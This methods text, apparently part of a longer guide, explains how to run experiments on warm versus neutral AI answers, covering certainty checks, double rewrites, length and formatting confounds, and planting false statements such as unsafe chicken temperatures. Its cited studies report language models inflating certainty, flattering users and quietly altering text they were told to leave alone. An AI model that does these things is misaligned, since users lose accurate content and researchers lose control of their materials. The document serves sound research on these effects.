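Readers can also rate certainty, clarity, competence and naturalness. Certainty needs the most attention, because language models often change it when they rewrite.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked people to compare how certain original texts and their rewrites sounded. They recruited 138 American adults with university degrees and kept 129 after quality checks. Each of the 240 pairs contained a scientific finding written by people and a model's paraphrase or news version of it. Each participant saw 20 pairs in random order, without knowing which text was the original, and rated on a five-point scale which one expressed the claim more confidently.

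The participants agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to kappa that also works for rating scales) of about 0.25. But each pair received about 11 ratings on average, and averaging them gives a much steadier result than one person's rating. Side-by-side comparison probably helps too, since readers who see only one text may not notice the difference between "suggests" and "shows".

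This experiment tested an automated judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and did not measure how often models distort certainty. The judge's ratings correlated 0.47 with the consensus of the participants, while the average participant's ratings correlated 0.34 with the consensus of the others. Belem and colleagues then used the judge to assess thousands of rewrites by five models.

By that measure, the models changed the certainty in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings they paraphrased and in 24% to 38% of sentences from radiology reports. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. In one case, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size."

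Better instructions helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty, the share of distorted scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common. Removing randomness from the models' word choice made distortion more frequent, and larger models didn't consistently distort less.

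Balanced errors are less harmful than errors in one direction, but they still spoil individual items. The greatest danger for a tone experiment is that warm and cold rewrites might change the content in different ways. If the warm versions sounded more certain, readers might trust them for that reason alone. Belem and colleagues did not ask for changes of tone, so we don't know how often this happens. A computer search for words such as "may" and "probably" can quickly catch missing or added hedges, but not a change from "suggests" to "shows."

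Three team members also judged 150 pairs in which models had deliberately raised, lowered or preserved certainty. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.74 for the raised and lowered pairs but only 0.22 for the preserved ones. Low agreement is therefore partly to be expected when two versions are well matched, because readers have little difference to judge.

Competence ratings are harder to interpret. If readers rate the warm version as more competent, the rewrite may have added expertise, or the warmth may have made the same content seem more competent (a halo effect). Rejecting every item with a competence difference could therefore remove the effect under study. Researchers should reread an item when its competence ratings differ, and reject it only if they find a fault in the text. Clarity ratings need the same caution, though researchers can test clarity more directly by asking readers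 what the answer recommends.

Naturalness is whether a version sounds like something an assistant would write. Readers could score a stilted cold version badly because it is awkward rather than because it is cold.

Failing to find a difference in ratings doesn't show that two versions are equal. Suppose the warm version scores 0.1 points higher for certainty, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.7. The true difference could be large enough to matter. The researcher should decide in advance how much difference is tolerable, say 0.3 points in either direction, and collect enough ratings to see whether the whole interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

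### Repairing and dropping items

When an item fails, the researcher should first try to repair it, as Labrie and colleagues did with their structuring phrases. The repaired version has to go through the checks again, preferably with new readers. If the item can't be fixed, the researcher should drop every version of it. Dropping only the warm answer to a difficult question would leave the neutral and cold groups with a harder set of questions. When a rewrite failed in one half of a matched pair, Wu and colleagues likewise dropped both halves.

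The researcher should report how many items failed the check and what they were about. Matched answers may be harder to write about grief than about cooking, for example. If most of the emotional questions are excluded, the results apply mainly to practical ones.

The researcher has to finish these checks before seeing the outcome data. Suppose that tone has no effect, and that by chance the warm-minus-cold differences for five items are +0.7, +0.3, 0, −0.2 and −0.8. Their average is zero. The researcher rereads the last item because −0.8 is surprising, and finds that the cold version gives slightly clearer advice. Dropping that item raises the average to +0.2.

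The fault may be real and the researcher honest, but they looked for faults only where the result was unwelcome. An equally careful reading of the +0.7 item might have found a fault there too. The wide disagreement among Wu and colleagues' annotators suggests that a motivated reader could find something wrong with many items. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing down the exclusion rules in advance and applying them to every item.

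If a serious fault turns up later, someone who hasn't seen the results can recheck all the items, and the researcher can report the analysis with and without the faulty ones. Wu and colleagues did this for rewrites that put a hedge before a number or comparison. They were testing AI models that check claims against evidence, and one model became more likely to accept true claims after a cautious rewrite. The increase was 6.2 percentage points with all the rewrites and 5.5 without the suspect ones, so those explained little of the effect.

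### Adding warmth and removing it

Rewrites that add a feature may be better than rewrites that remove one. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini add features to some answers and remove them from others while leaving everything else alone. Two models then scored the rewrites from 1 to 10. When the instructions only named the feature, the two models gave additions 9.38 and 9.44, and removals 7.97 and 8.43.

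The comparison used only 50 pairs of answers, no people scored the rewrites, and the additions and removals started from different texts. The features varied widely and weren't specifically about warmth. Still, the result makes sense, because a model can add a friendly sentence without changing the others, but to remove warmth from a whole answer it has to find all of it and repair the remaining text. It may delete some advice along with the sympathy around it.

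This casts doubt on cold versions made from warm originals, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' training data. The gap nearly disappeared when He and colleagues had a model first pick out the passages that showed the feature and then base its edits on them. Removals then scored 9.32 and 9.19. A researcher could do the same for tone by marking the warm phrases by hand and telling the model to change only those. Starting from a neutral answer avoids the problem for the warm version, though a cold one may still need some removal.

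### The double rewrite

A rewriting model leaves traces, such as words it uses often, so comparing an original warm answer with a neutral rewrite mixes the effect of tone with the effect of rewriting.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, proposed a solution for studying reward models. The name stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. Their idea is to rewrite the answer twice and compare the two rewrites, so that both have passed through the same model. Write Re(*x*, neutral) for a neutral rewrite of answer *x*. For a warm original, the procedure is:

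1. Tell the model to make *x* neutral and change nothing else. This gives Re(*x*, neutral).
2. Tell the same model to make that text warm. This gives Re(Re(*x*, neutral), warm).
3. Put *x* aside and compare the two rewrites.

A neutral original needs the opposite order.

| Original | Neutral version to show | Warm version to show |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | Re(*x*, neutral) | Re(Re(*x*, neutral), warm) |
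| Neutral | Re(Re(*x*, warm), neutral) | Re(*x*, warm) |

Let *R* be the rating of a text, and let δᵢ be the rating of the warm version of item *i* minus the rating of its neutral version. For a warm original,

δᵢ = *R*(Re(Re(*x*ᵢ, neutral), warm)) − *R*(Re(*x*ᵢ, neutral))

and for a neutral one,

δᵢ = *R*(Re(*x*ᵢ, warm)) − *R*(Re(Re(*x*ᵢ, warm), neutral))

The estimated effect of warmth is the average of δᵢ over all items. Calculating the average separately for warm and neutral originals is also useful, because the two groups may cover different subjects. If the average is 0.3 for 10 warm originals and 0.5 for 30 neutral ones, the overall estimate is (10 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.5) / 40 = 0.45.

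Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, a feature that should have no effect. They added typos only to the reviews that did, then had GPT-4o change the openings. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review that began "It wsa great" scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which began "Great," and its second, which began "It was great," both scored −5.6.

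Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the initial vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

### When the traces cancel

The method depends on two assumptions. One is that the model's accidental changes follow the same distribution whether it is adding warmth or removing it. The other is that these changes affect ratings by the same amount in warm and neutral texts. The rating of a rewrite is then a sum, *a*(tone, content) + *b*(*u*), where *u* stands for the accidental changes. For a warm original, the difference between the two rewrites is

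δ = *a*(warm, content) − *a*(neutral, content) + *b*(*u*₂) − *b*(*u*₁)

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the accidental changes in the first and second rewrites. Because they have the same distribution, *b*(*u*₂) − *b*(*u*₁) averages zero over many items, which leaves the effect of tone. In any single item, the accidental changes may not cancel.

Both assumptions could fail in a tone experiment. Results from He and colleagues suggest that models make more accidental changes when they remove a feature than when they add one. The traces may also affect readers differently depending on the tone. For example, polished prose could make a neutral answer seem expert but a warm one seem insincere.

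Changes can also accumulate. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase radiology sentences repeatedly, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. If certainty keeps rising, a version rewritten twice will sound more certain than one rewritten once. When the original is warm, the warm version is the one rewritten twice. Using equal numbers of warm and neutral originals would help, because each tone would then get the extra rewrite equally often.

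The feature being changed also has to make sense for the text. Reber and colleagues tried changing the sentiment of an assistant's question about whether a user wanted to fold clothes to always be the same size or perfectly square. The question had no clear sentiment. After a positive rewrite and then a negative one, the assistant asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square."

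A model asked for a cold version of a one-line answer about converting miles to kilometers may add irritation, because the answer has no warmth to remove. Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by reading samples and used only datasets in which the feature was clear. They also found that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, so the instructions should forbid this if any of the answers contain questions.

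### Double rewrites with human readers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare double rewrites. The researchers studied five features, including length, jargon and sycophancy, which they defined as excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they used 100 pairs of rewrites and took the majority choice of three people for each pair. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

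With 100 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so a modest preference in either direction is still possible. Taking the majority vote also discards information, because a two-to-one vote counts as much as a unanimous one. A tone experiment can keep the individual judgments instead.

A researcher can also apply the method to human ratings, with readers never seeing the original. One way is to randomly assign readers to see one version of each item and let *R* be the mean rating from everyone who saw that version. Another is to show readers both versions side by side and have them choose one, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study.

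RATE compares only two values of a feature, so a third tone requires an extension. An untested option is to make a neutral rewrite of every original, then have the same model make separate warm, cold and neutral versions of that rewrite. All three versions would have gone through two rewrites, so none would have accumulated changes over more rewrites than the others. The model may still change less in the neutral version, where it doesn't have to alter the tone.

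A double rewrite can't remove a change that always comes with warmth. If the model adds "everything will be fine" to every warm answer, that promise will appear in the warm version and not in the neutral one, however many times the model rewrites them. Extra length can persist in the same way. Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample sycophantic answer about exercise includes praise for the user's "insightful" question and the statement that the user is "absolutely right to ask" it, which changes the stance as well as the tone. The claim comparison and the readers' checks therefore have to cover the final rewrites, which participants will see.

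## Length, formatting and other features that change with tone

A warm version can have the same content as the neutral one but differ in length and layout. Sympathy and encouragement usually take whole sentences, and writers tend to put the sympathy first. In the pasta example, the warm version is 18 words longer and has 10 words about the ruined dinner before the altitude. Warm versions often have exclamation marks and emojis too. If readers prefer the warm version, they may like its kindness, its length or its livelier look.

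Asking a model for a short answer may not control its length. In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024), researchers told several models to reply to people's posts in 100 to 150 words, but the replies tended to run longer. Llama 2's replies had more exclamation marks and emojis, while Mistral's had more condolences. Apologies and emojis were among the strongest predictors of how empathetic readers found a reply, although the broken heart was the only emoji with a statistically significant effect.

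Warm answers aren't always longer. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm wrote shorter answers than the original models. The team's prompt for cold training texts asked for concise messages, so any difference in length between the warm and cold texts may have come partly from the prompt. Researchers should count the words in every version.

### Length and formatting in people's votes

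People often choose the longer of two answers. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. But longer answers may also contain more information, so this figure doesn't measure how much people value length itself.

Formatting is hard to separate from length because long answers tend to have more bold text and more lists. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. When bold text was the only formatting feature considered, an answer with one standard deviation more of it than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning. Accounting for headers, lists, emojis and code blocks reduced this to 19%. In a slightly smaller set of votes, also accounting for length and vocabulary reduced the figure from 20.4% to 11%.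 The estimate for emojis fell from 8.8% to 3.5% after accounting for the other formatting features.

These figures don't measure the causal effect of bold text or emojis, because better models may also format their answers more. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed could settle the question.

Formatting is much easier to control than length because every version can have the same headings, lists, bold text and paragraph breaks. Emojis are harder to classify because they are both decoration and a sign of warmth. A researcher studying the warmth of the wording should leave them out of every version. One who includes them should describe the treatment as "warm wording with emojis," since the results may not apply to warm answers without them.

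Researchers can also control where the answer appears in the response. If the warm phrases come first, as the praise did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment on a flood budget, readers reach the information later. Moving those phrases to the end for some readers would show whether the delay matters.

### Forty seconds of compassion

An early medical experiment added warmth to a video, which also made it longer. For *Can 40 seconds of compassion reduce patient anxiety?* (1999), Fogarty, Curbow and colleagues recruited 123 healthy breast cancer survivors and 87 women who had not had cancer. Each woman watched a video about high-dose and low-dose chemotherapy for metastatic breast cancer, including the side effects and chances of survival.

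Half of the women saw a standard video, and the other half saw one with two extra segments, lasting about 40 seconds. In these segments, the doctor acknowledged the patient's concerns, offered support, validated her emotions, touched her hand and tried to reassure her, according to *Less than a minute of physician compassion can reduce anxiety in women*, a summary by the US health agency AHRQ.

Women who saw the longer video gave the doctor a mean compassion score of 220, compared with 137 in the other group. They were also less anxious afterward, scoring 40 compared with 45 on a standard questionnaire, adjusted for their anxiety beforehand. The extra segments did not affect which treatment the women chose, and both groups remembered relatively little of the information.

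The more compassionate video was also 40 seconds longer, so length is a confound. It probably doesn't explain the difference in compassion scores, since another 40 seconds about chemotherapy would hardly have raised them by 83 points. The anxiety result is less clear, because a break from alarming information might calm people whatever the doctor says during it, and the attempt at reassurance may have changed the content. A third video with 40 seconds of neutral conversation would have tested whether a break alone reduces anxiety.

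However, Fogarty and colleagues made the right comparison for a doctor deciding whether to spend time comforting a patient, because comforting a patient always takes some time and that time is part of the decision.

### Separating tone from length

Suppose that readers rate four versions of an answer for usefulness on a seven-point scale, with these mean ratings:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
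| Neutral | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Warm | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Warmth adds only 0.2 points at either length, and the extra length adds 0.3 in either tone. A careless experimenter who compared the long warm version with the short neutral one would measure both effects together, a difference of 0.5 points.

**Trimming the warm version** gives the effect of tone in short answers, which is 5.0 − 4.8 = 0.2. But the writer may trim away the warmth or the content. In the pasta example, replacing the expressions of sympathy and hope with "So sorry about dinner!" cuts the warm version from 59 words to 45, close to the neutral version's 41. The apology now sounds a little offhand, so the researcher would have to measure the warmth again. To save more words, a writer might also remove "probably," which would make the answer more certain.

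Researchers can ask a model to shorten its own replies. In *EmPO* (2024), a study of empathetic chatbots, one model's replies averaged 152 characters, while those of the model trained for empathy averaged 63. The researchers found that length affected the human ratings, so they told the first model to write shorter messages and limited its output, which brought its average down to 75 characters. A hard limit can cut a reply off mid-sentence, so someone should check the replies for this.

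**Adding filler to the neutral version** shows the effect of tone in long answers, which is 5.3 − 5.1 = 0.2. The filler must be neither warm nor informative. The neutral pasta answer could open with "You asked why the pasta was still hard at dinner" and close with "That is the answer to your cooking question." It would then have 59 words, like the original warm version, and both would mention the altitude after 10 words.

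The filler is tedious, and if readers dislike it, they will rate the neutral version lower, making the warm version look better than it should. Filler can also weaken an argument. In their report on the flood-budget experiment, Yazan and colleagues cite the dilution effect, a finding from 1981 that irrelevant information reduces the influence of relevant information on people's judgments. An experiment whose only neutral version is padded can't show whether the padding did any harm.

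An experiment can separate the effects of tone and length by including a short and a long version of the answer in each of two tones. Researchers can then measure the effect of tone at each length and the effect of length in each tone. The long versions should be the short ones with the same filler added. If the warm version is lengthened with extra sympathy instead, it will be warmer as well as longer.

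The four versions also show whether tone and length interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose the long warm version had scored 5.6 instead of 5.3. Trimming would still give a tone effect of 0.2, but adding filler would give 0.5. Both would be correct, because warmth would help long answers more than short ones. The long warm version would score 0.8 higher than the short neutral one, with 0.2 from tone, 0.3 from length and 0.3 from their interaction.

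Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If 400 people each rate one of four versions, with 100 people per version and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error is about 0.3 points for the average effect of tone and about 0.6 points for the difference between its effects in long and short answers. An experiment of this size would probably miss the effects in the table.

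Researchers can vary formatting in the same way. *RM-Bench* (2024), a test for reward models, has three versions of each answer: a short plain one, a long plain one and a long formatted one. GPT-4o made the long plain version by removing the formatting from the long formatted one, with instructions not to change the content. Researchers could use these two long versions to measure how formatting affects human raters. The short version is less useful for measuring the effect of length because it contains only the key information. A tone experiment would need a short version that makes every claim in the long ones.

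**Adjusting statistically** means leaving the lengths as they are and including them in a regression such as

rating = *a* + *b* × warm + *c* × words

where "warm" is 1 for a warm version and 0 for a neutral one. The coefficient *b* is meant to be the difference between warm and neutral answers of equal length. With the ratings in the table, it would be 0.2.

Chatbot Arena adjusts for length and formatting when it ranks models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that this adjustment changed the ranking. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) explains that the adjustment estimates what people would prefer if every model wrote in the same style. The paper also found that length mattered more than any formatting feature.

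If every warm version is exactly 18 words longer than its neutral counterpart, and readers' ratings of each pair are the only evidence, a regression can't separate the effects of tone and length. If the extra length varies, the regression can estimate the two effects separately, but the estimates depend on assumptions about how length affects ratings.

The effect of length may not be linear. In the French data, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among answers of below-median length, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer answers. A regression that assumes the same effect at every length would correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

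### Whether to count the extra words

If warm answers are normally longer, the 0.5-point difference is the effect of warmth together with the added length, and the 0.2-point difference is the effect of warmth alone. A company releasing a warmer chatbot would want the 0.5-point figure, but it should also test warmer answers on users in a hurry, because someone with a bleeding hand may not want to read two sentences of sympathy before the instructions.

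A developer studying why raters prefer warm answers needs to know how much of the 0.5 advantage comes from each feature. If length accounts for 0.3, the developer could remove more than half of the advantage by shortening the answers, without making the chatbot any colder.

Some of the length can't be separated from tone, since "I'm so sorry" takes three words. Adding three neutral words to the other version makes the total word counts equal, but the answers still differ in length if the words that convey tone are excluded. Comparing them can show only whether three words of sympathy have more effect than three other words.

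### Adjusting for something the rewrite changed

Statistical adjustment works best for features that existed before the treatment, such as a reader's age or the difficulty of a question. Rewriting an answer to change its tone may also change its length, and adjusting for length then removes whatever part of the effect came through it. The researcher may want that, but the adjustment can also make an effect appear where none exists.

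Suppose an experiment has one simple question and one complicated one. The neutral answer to the simple question is 40 words long, the neutral answer to the complicated question is 60, and the warm versions are each 20 words longer. Readers rate answers to the simple question 5 and answers to the complicated one 4, whatever their tone or length.

| Question | Neutral version | Warm version | Rating of either |
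|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40 words | 60 words | 5 |
| Complicated | 60 words | 80 words | 4 |

Comparing the average scores of the warm and neutral answers correctly shows no effect. But a researcher who wants to compare answers of equal length has to use the two with 60 words. The warm one answers the simple question and scores 5, while the neutral one answers the complicated question and scores 4, so warmth seems to add a point.

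The regression is wrong in the same way. It estimates that warmth adds 1 point and each extra word subtracts 0.05, so 20 extra words would cancel the benefit of warmth. Neither effect is real, because both estimates come from the difference between the questions.

Comparing versions of the same item would prevent this error, but it wouldn't help if the amount of added text depended on something else that affects ratings. For example, a model may add more sympathetic text to an answer about a death than to one about a printer, and people may also respond differently to warmth when the subject is a death.

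The problem is worse in live chats, where the length of the answers depends partly on the user. Anxious people may ask for more explanation, and a warm chatbot may encourage them to. Researchers who compare only users who received equally long answers could then be comparing different kinds of people, and so lose the benefit of random assignment.

When Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for length, the effect of warm training on errors fell only from 7.43 percentage points to 6.99. Their warm models' answers were 143 characters shorter on average, and each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so length could account for only about half a point of the effect. Length was therefore not the main explanation, unless the estimated relationship between length and errors was badly wrong.

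### The flood-budget experiment

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned 407 people in the United Kingdom to one of four AI assistants, each of which argued against experts who wanted a risk budget for a flood barrier. Two assistants were warm and two were neutral. One of each kind tailored its explanations to the person's work, studies or hobbies by mentioning that background and using analogies from it. All four had the same counterarguments.

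Before and after the chat, people rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100 and said whether they would approve the budget. The researchers measured persuasion by how far that confidence fell:

| | Not tailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm | 4.0 | 8.2 |

Without tailoring, warmth made the assistant 7.7 points less persuasive after adjustment for people's personality, AI literacy and use of chatbots (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3). With tailoring, warmth made it 4.0 points more persuasive, though this could have been chance. The difference between the two effects was 11.7 points (interval about 2 to 21). Averaged over both kinds of assistant, warmth had no detectable effect.

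The evidence for the pattern is moderate. The researchers calculated that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of warmth alone only if the effect was at least about 9.5 points. Experiments often overestimate significant effects that are too small for them to detect reliably, so the true effect of warmth could easily be less than 7 points.

Neither the tone nor the tailoring detectably changed people's decisions. With each of the four assistants, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a change of a few points in confidence may not be enough to reverse a yes-or-no decision.

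The fixed template kept warm answers about as long as neutral ones, despite the added praise. Untailored answers averaged 97.5 words in the neutral tone and 97.6 in the warm tone, while tailored answers averaged 118.5 and 118.8. Tailoring added about 21 words in either tone, mostly through the sentence about the person's background and longer bullet points.

Warm answers were easier to read, even though all the answers followed the same template. Warmth raised the Flesch reading ease score, which is higher for text with shorter words and sentences, from 26.4 to 33.9 in untailored answers and from 39.6 to 44.3 in tailored ones. A short greeting could account for some of this, but the score for the untailored bullet points also rose, from 17.6 to 21.2, so the assistants must have worded the same arguments somewhat differently.

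Yazan and colleagues then added length and readability to their main statistical model. The estimates below are converted from their standardized results into points of confidence, and negative numbers mean less persuasion.

| Effect | Unadjusted | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for readability | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth without tailoring | −7.2 | −7.2 | −4.6 | −4.2 |
| Tailoring without warmth | −7.1 | −4.6 | −2.5 | +1.6 |
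| Interaction | +11.3 | +11.3 | +10.4 | +10.3 |

Adjusting for length did not change the effect of warmth, as expected, since the warm and neutral answers were equally long. Adjusting for readability reduced the effect by about a third, and it was no longer statistically significant. The effect of tailoring lost significance after either adjustment, but the interaction remained significant.

Readability didn't significantly predict persuasion, either in the model or within any of the four groups, where everyone had the same kind of assistant. The results therefore don't establish that the warm assistant was less persuasive because its answers were easier to read. Readability varied much more between the groups than within them, so the model had little information to separate its effect from that of warmth. The published p-values imply that the standard error of the warmth effect rose from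 about 3.3 to 4.1 points, so the effect lost significance partly because the estimate became less precise.

Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that their adjusted models can't separate length and readability from warmth and tailoring, and they treat the unadjusted estimates as the effects of the assistants people used. Their design gives better evidence about length than the adjusted models do. Tailoring added the same number of words in both tones but made only the neutral assistant less persuasive, so the extra words alone can't explain why the effect of tailoring depended on tone.

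Tailoring also raised the neutral assistant's warmth rating from 4.24 to 4.73 out of 7. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may have suited a warm assistant and seemed out of place in a neutral one, but they did not ask people how natural the answers sounded. They recommend that future experiments ask this and match the length of the answers in advance. Researchers who use prewritten texts instead of a live chat can also match reading ease in advance.

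## Planting errors in warm and flat answers

To test whether tone affects how well people notice errors, researchers put the same false statement into a warm answer and a flat, or neutral, one and count how many people accept each. Comparing two correct answers in different tones shows which one people like better, but it can't show whether they would notice an error.

Wrong answers alone aren't enough. Suppose 52% of people accept the wrong answer when it's warm and 40% when it's flat. Warmth may have made the error harder to notice, or it may have made people readier to accept any answer at all. The researcher needs right answers in both tones to tell these apart, which makes four versions of each item:

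| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Cook the chicken until the thickest part reaches 74 degrees Celsius. | Cook the chicken until the thickest part reaches 54 degrees Celsius. |
| Warm | I hope your parents enjoy their visit! Cook the chicken until the thickest part reaches 74 degrees Celsius. | I hope your parents enjoy their visit! Cook the chicken until the thickest part reaches 54 degrees Celsius. |

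Warmth might make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, or it might make them worse at telling wrong answers from right ones. It might also make people more likely to forgive a chatbot and keep trusting it after they learn of an error. To measure this last effect, researchers also have to tell every participant about the error.

Each person should see only one version of each answer, because someone who has just read "74 degrees" will easily spot the error in "54 degrees." The researcher can rotate the versions across people so that all four appear equally often for every question.

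### Choosing the errors

Errors vary in severity, which is how much harm they would do to someone who believed them, and in detectability, which is how likely a reader is to notice them. The two don't have to go together:

| | Hard to notice | Easy to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | At 1,500 meters, water boils at about 90 °C. | At 1,500 meters, water boils at about 195 °C. |
| Serious harm | Cook chicken to 54 °C. | Cook chicken to 24 °C. |

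The true boiling point is about 95 °C, but a cook who believes either false figure will probably still follow the advice to boil the pasta longer. An error about cooking chicken is more serious, because undercooked chicken can make people ill. A false cooking temperature of 54 °C might look plausible because it suits a medium-rare steak, while 24 °C is obviously wrong because it is the temperature of a warm room. If all the serious errors in an experiment were also obvious, the researcher couldn't tell whether people resisted them because of the stakes or because they were easy to spot.

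The most useful errors are ones that some people notice and others miss. If almost nobody accepts "24 °C" in a flat answer, or almost everybody accepts "90 °C," tone can make little difference. Researchers can test the flat versions in a pilot and choose errors that perhaps 30% to 70% of people accept.

The researcher also needs to know what people believe before they read any answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tried out 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability on 90 students before using them to test AI advice. On average, 47% of the students chose the right option, with a range of 19% to 88% across questions. When 81% of people get a question wrong unaided, most of those who accept a wrong AI answer to it probably believed it already.

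In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore two chatbots' conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhea and a tension headache. One chatbot followed medical guidelines. The other recommended treatments that are common in India but go against the guidelines, such as antibiotics for the cold. Most participants preferred the second chatbot's advice. People may accept an error that fits their expectations this well, whatever the tone of the answer.

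A planted error should also be indisputably false. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues looked for questions that chatbots get wrong and used the most common misleading answer from search results as the error. The errors were realistic, but some were debatable. One question asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot's right answer was 2009, and its wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. The researchers acknowledge that sources disagree and that the answer depends on how "basic human right" is interpreted. Participants did worse on this question than on any other, and some who chose 2000 may have interpreted the phrase differently.

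*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologize, covered only errors contained in a single response that a user could plausibly detect. It also left out flattery, which would not suit a tone experiment anyway because it changes the answer's stance.

### Keeping the error the same in both tones

The false statement needs the same words and the same degree of certainty in both versions. Certainty matters especially because crowdworkers miss more factual errors in assertive answers, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). If only the warm version hedges, for example with "I think it's about 54 degrees," its readers may be more alert to the error than readers of the flat version.

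A rewriting model may correct the planted error without flagging the change. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only the opening words, it also fixed typos they had planted, and a model could do the same with facts. It could also leave the error in place but weaken it, for example by adding that many guides recommend a higher temperature. If either change happened only in the warm versions, warmth would seem to protect people from errors.

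The safest procedure is to plant the error last:

1. Write the right answer in both tones and check that the content matches.
2. Choose the phrase that will carry the error and make sure it is identical in both versions.
3. Replace that phrase by hand with the same false one in each.
4. Reread both wrong answers for anything that contradicts the error.

If the model is rewriting a text that already contains the error, the researcher can replace the false phrase with a placeholder and restore it afterward. Telling the model that the statement is deliberately false and must stay is riskier, because the model may still add a correction elsewhere or refuse to write dangerous advice. A computer search can confirm that the false phrase is still there, but a person has to check the rest of the text.

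Yazan and colleagues instead had their warm chatbot rewrite answers that already contained the errors. The errors came with the explanations and links a real chatbot would give, so the right and wrong answers differed in more than one fact. These extra differences matter little when comparing tones, because each warm answer came from a matching neutral one.

The chatbot could search the web in the live chat that followed, so it might have corrected its error for some people and not for others, and the warm and neutral chatbots might have done this at different rates. The problem was limited because, on each question, more than three-quarters of participants sent no messages.

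### Revealing the error

If tone affects who notices an error, comparing only the people who noticed it in the warm and flat answers is a misleading way to test whether warmth makes people judge the error less harshly. If warmth hid the error from all but the most careful readers, for example, those who noticed it in the warm answer would be unusually careful, and perhaps unusually unforgiving. The comparison would then adjust for something the treatment had changed, as adjusting for length does.

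It's better to tell everyone, in the same neutral words, whether the answer they read was right, and then measure how readily they accept the next one. Suppose 75% of people accept a flat chatbot's next answer if its last one was right, and 50% if it was wrong. The penalty for an error is 25 percentage points. If the figures for a warm chatbot are 80% and 70%, the penalty is 10 points, so warmth has reduced the penalty by 15 points.

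Without such feedback, people may never penalize an assistant for its errors. Jones and colleagues had people discuss questions with an AI assistant that was consistently right or consistently wrong in the first four conversations. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the previously accurate assistant later persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no more wary of the assistant that had been wrong every time. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, but the researchers hadn't assigned assistants to flatter people or not, so this doesn't show that flattery caused the success.

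The chatbot's reaction to its error can also be a confound. *Who's Sorry Now* compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies. Explaining what went wrong adds claims, and even a short apology shows that the chatbot has accepted the correction. A researcher studying the tone of the original answer should leave apologies out or use the same one for every participant.

Everyone who takes part, including people who quit early, also needs a debriefing, since some will otherwise leave believing something false. Jones and colleagues said in the consent form that the study required some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. This warns people without revealing which answers are wrong. A good debriefing lists each false statement with its correction, and may ask people to repeat the correct version.

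Correcting dangerous errors immediately is safer, because someone who reads wrong advice about cooking chicken may follow it within hours. But the correction will also affect how people judge later answers, so the researcher can put such errors last or avoid them.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, a way of analyzing how people tell two kinds of things apart, separates people's ability to recognize errors from their general willingness to accept answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to people deciding whether to take an AI system's advice. Following right advice counts as a hit, and following wrong advice as a false alarm.

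The theory assumes that every answer gives the reader an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers seem more likely to be right on average, but the impressions overlap because some wrong answers look convincing and some right ones look doubtful. The reader accepts any answer that seems likely enough to pass a threshold. In the usual version, the impressions of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width.

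Let *H* be the share of right answers that people accept and *F* the share of wrong answers they accept. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.50) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1. Then

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

c = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

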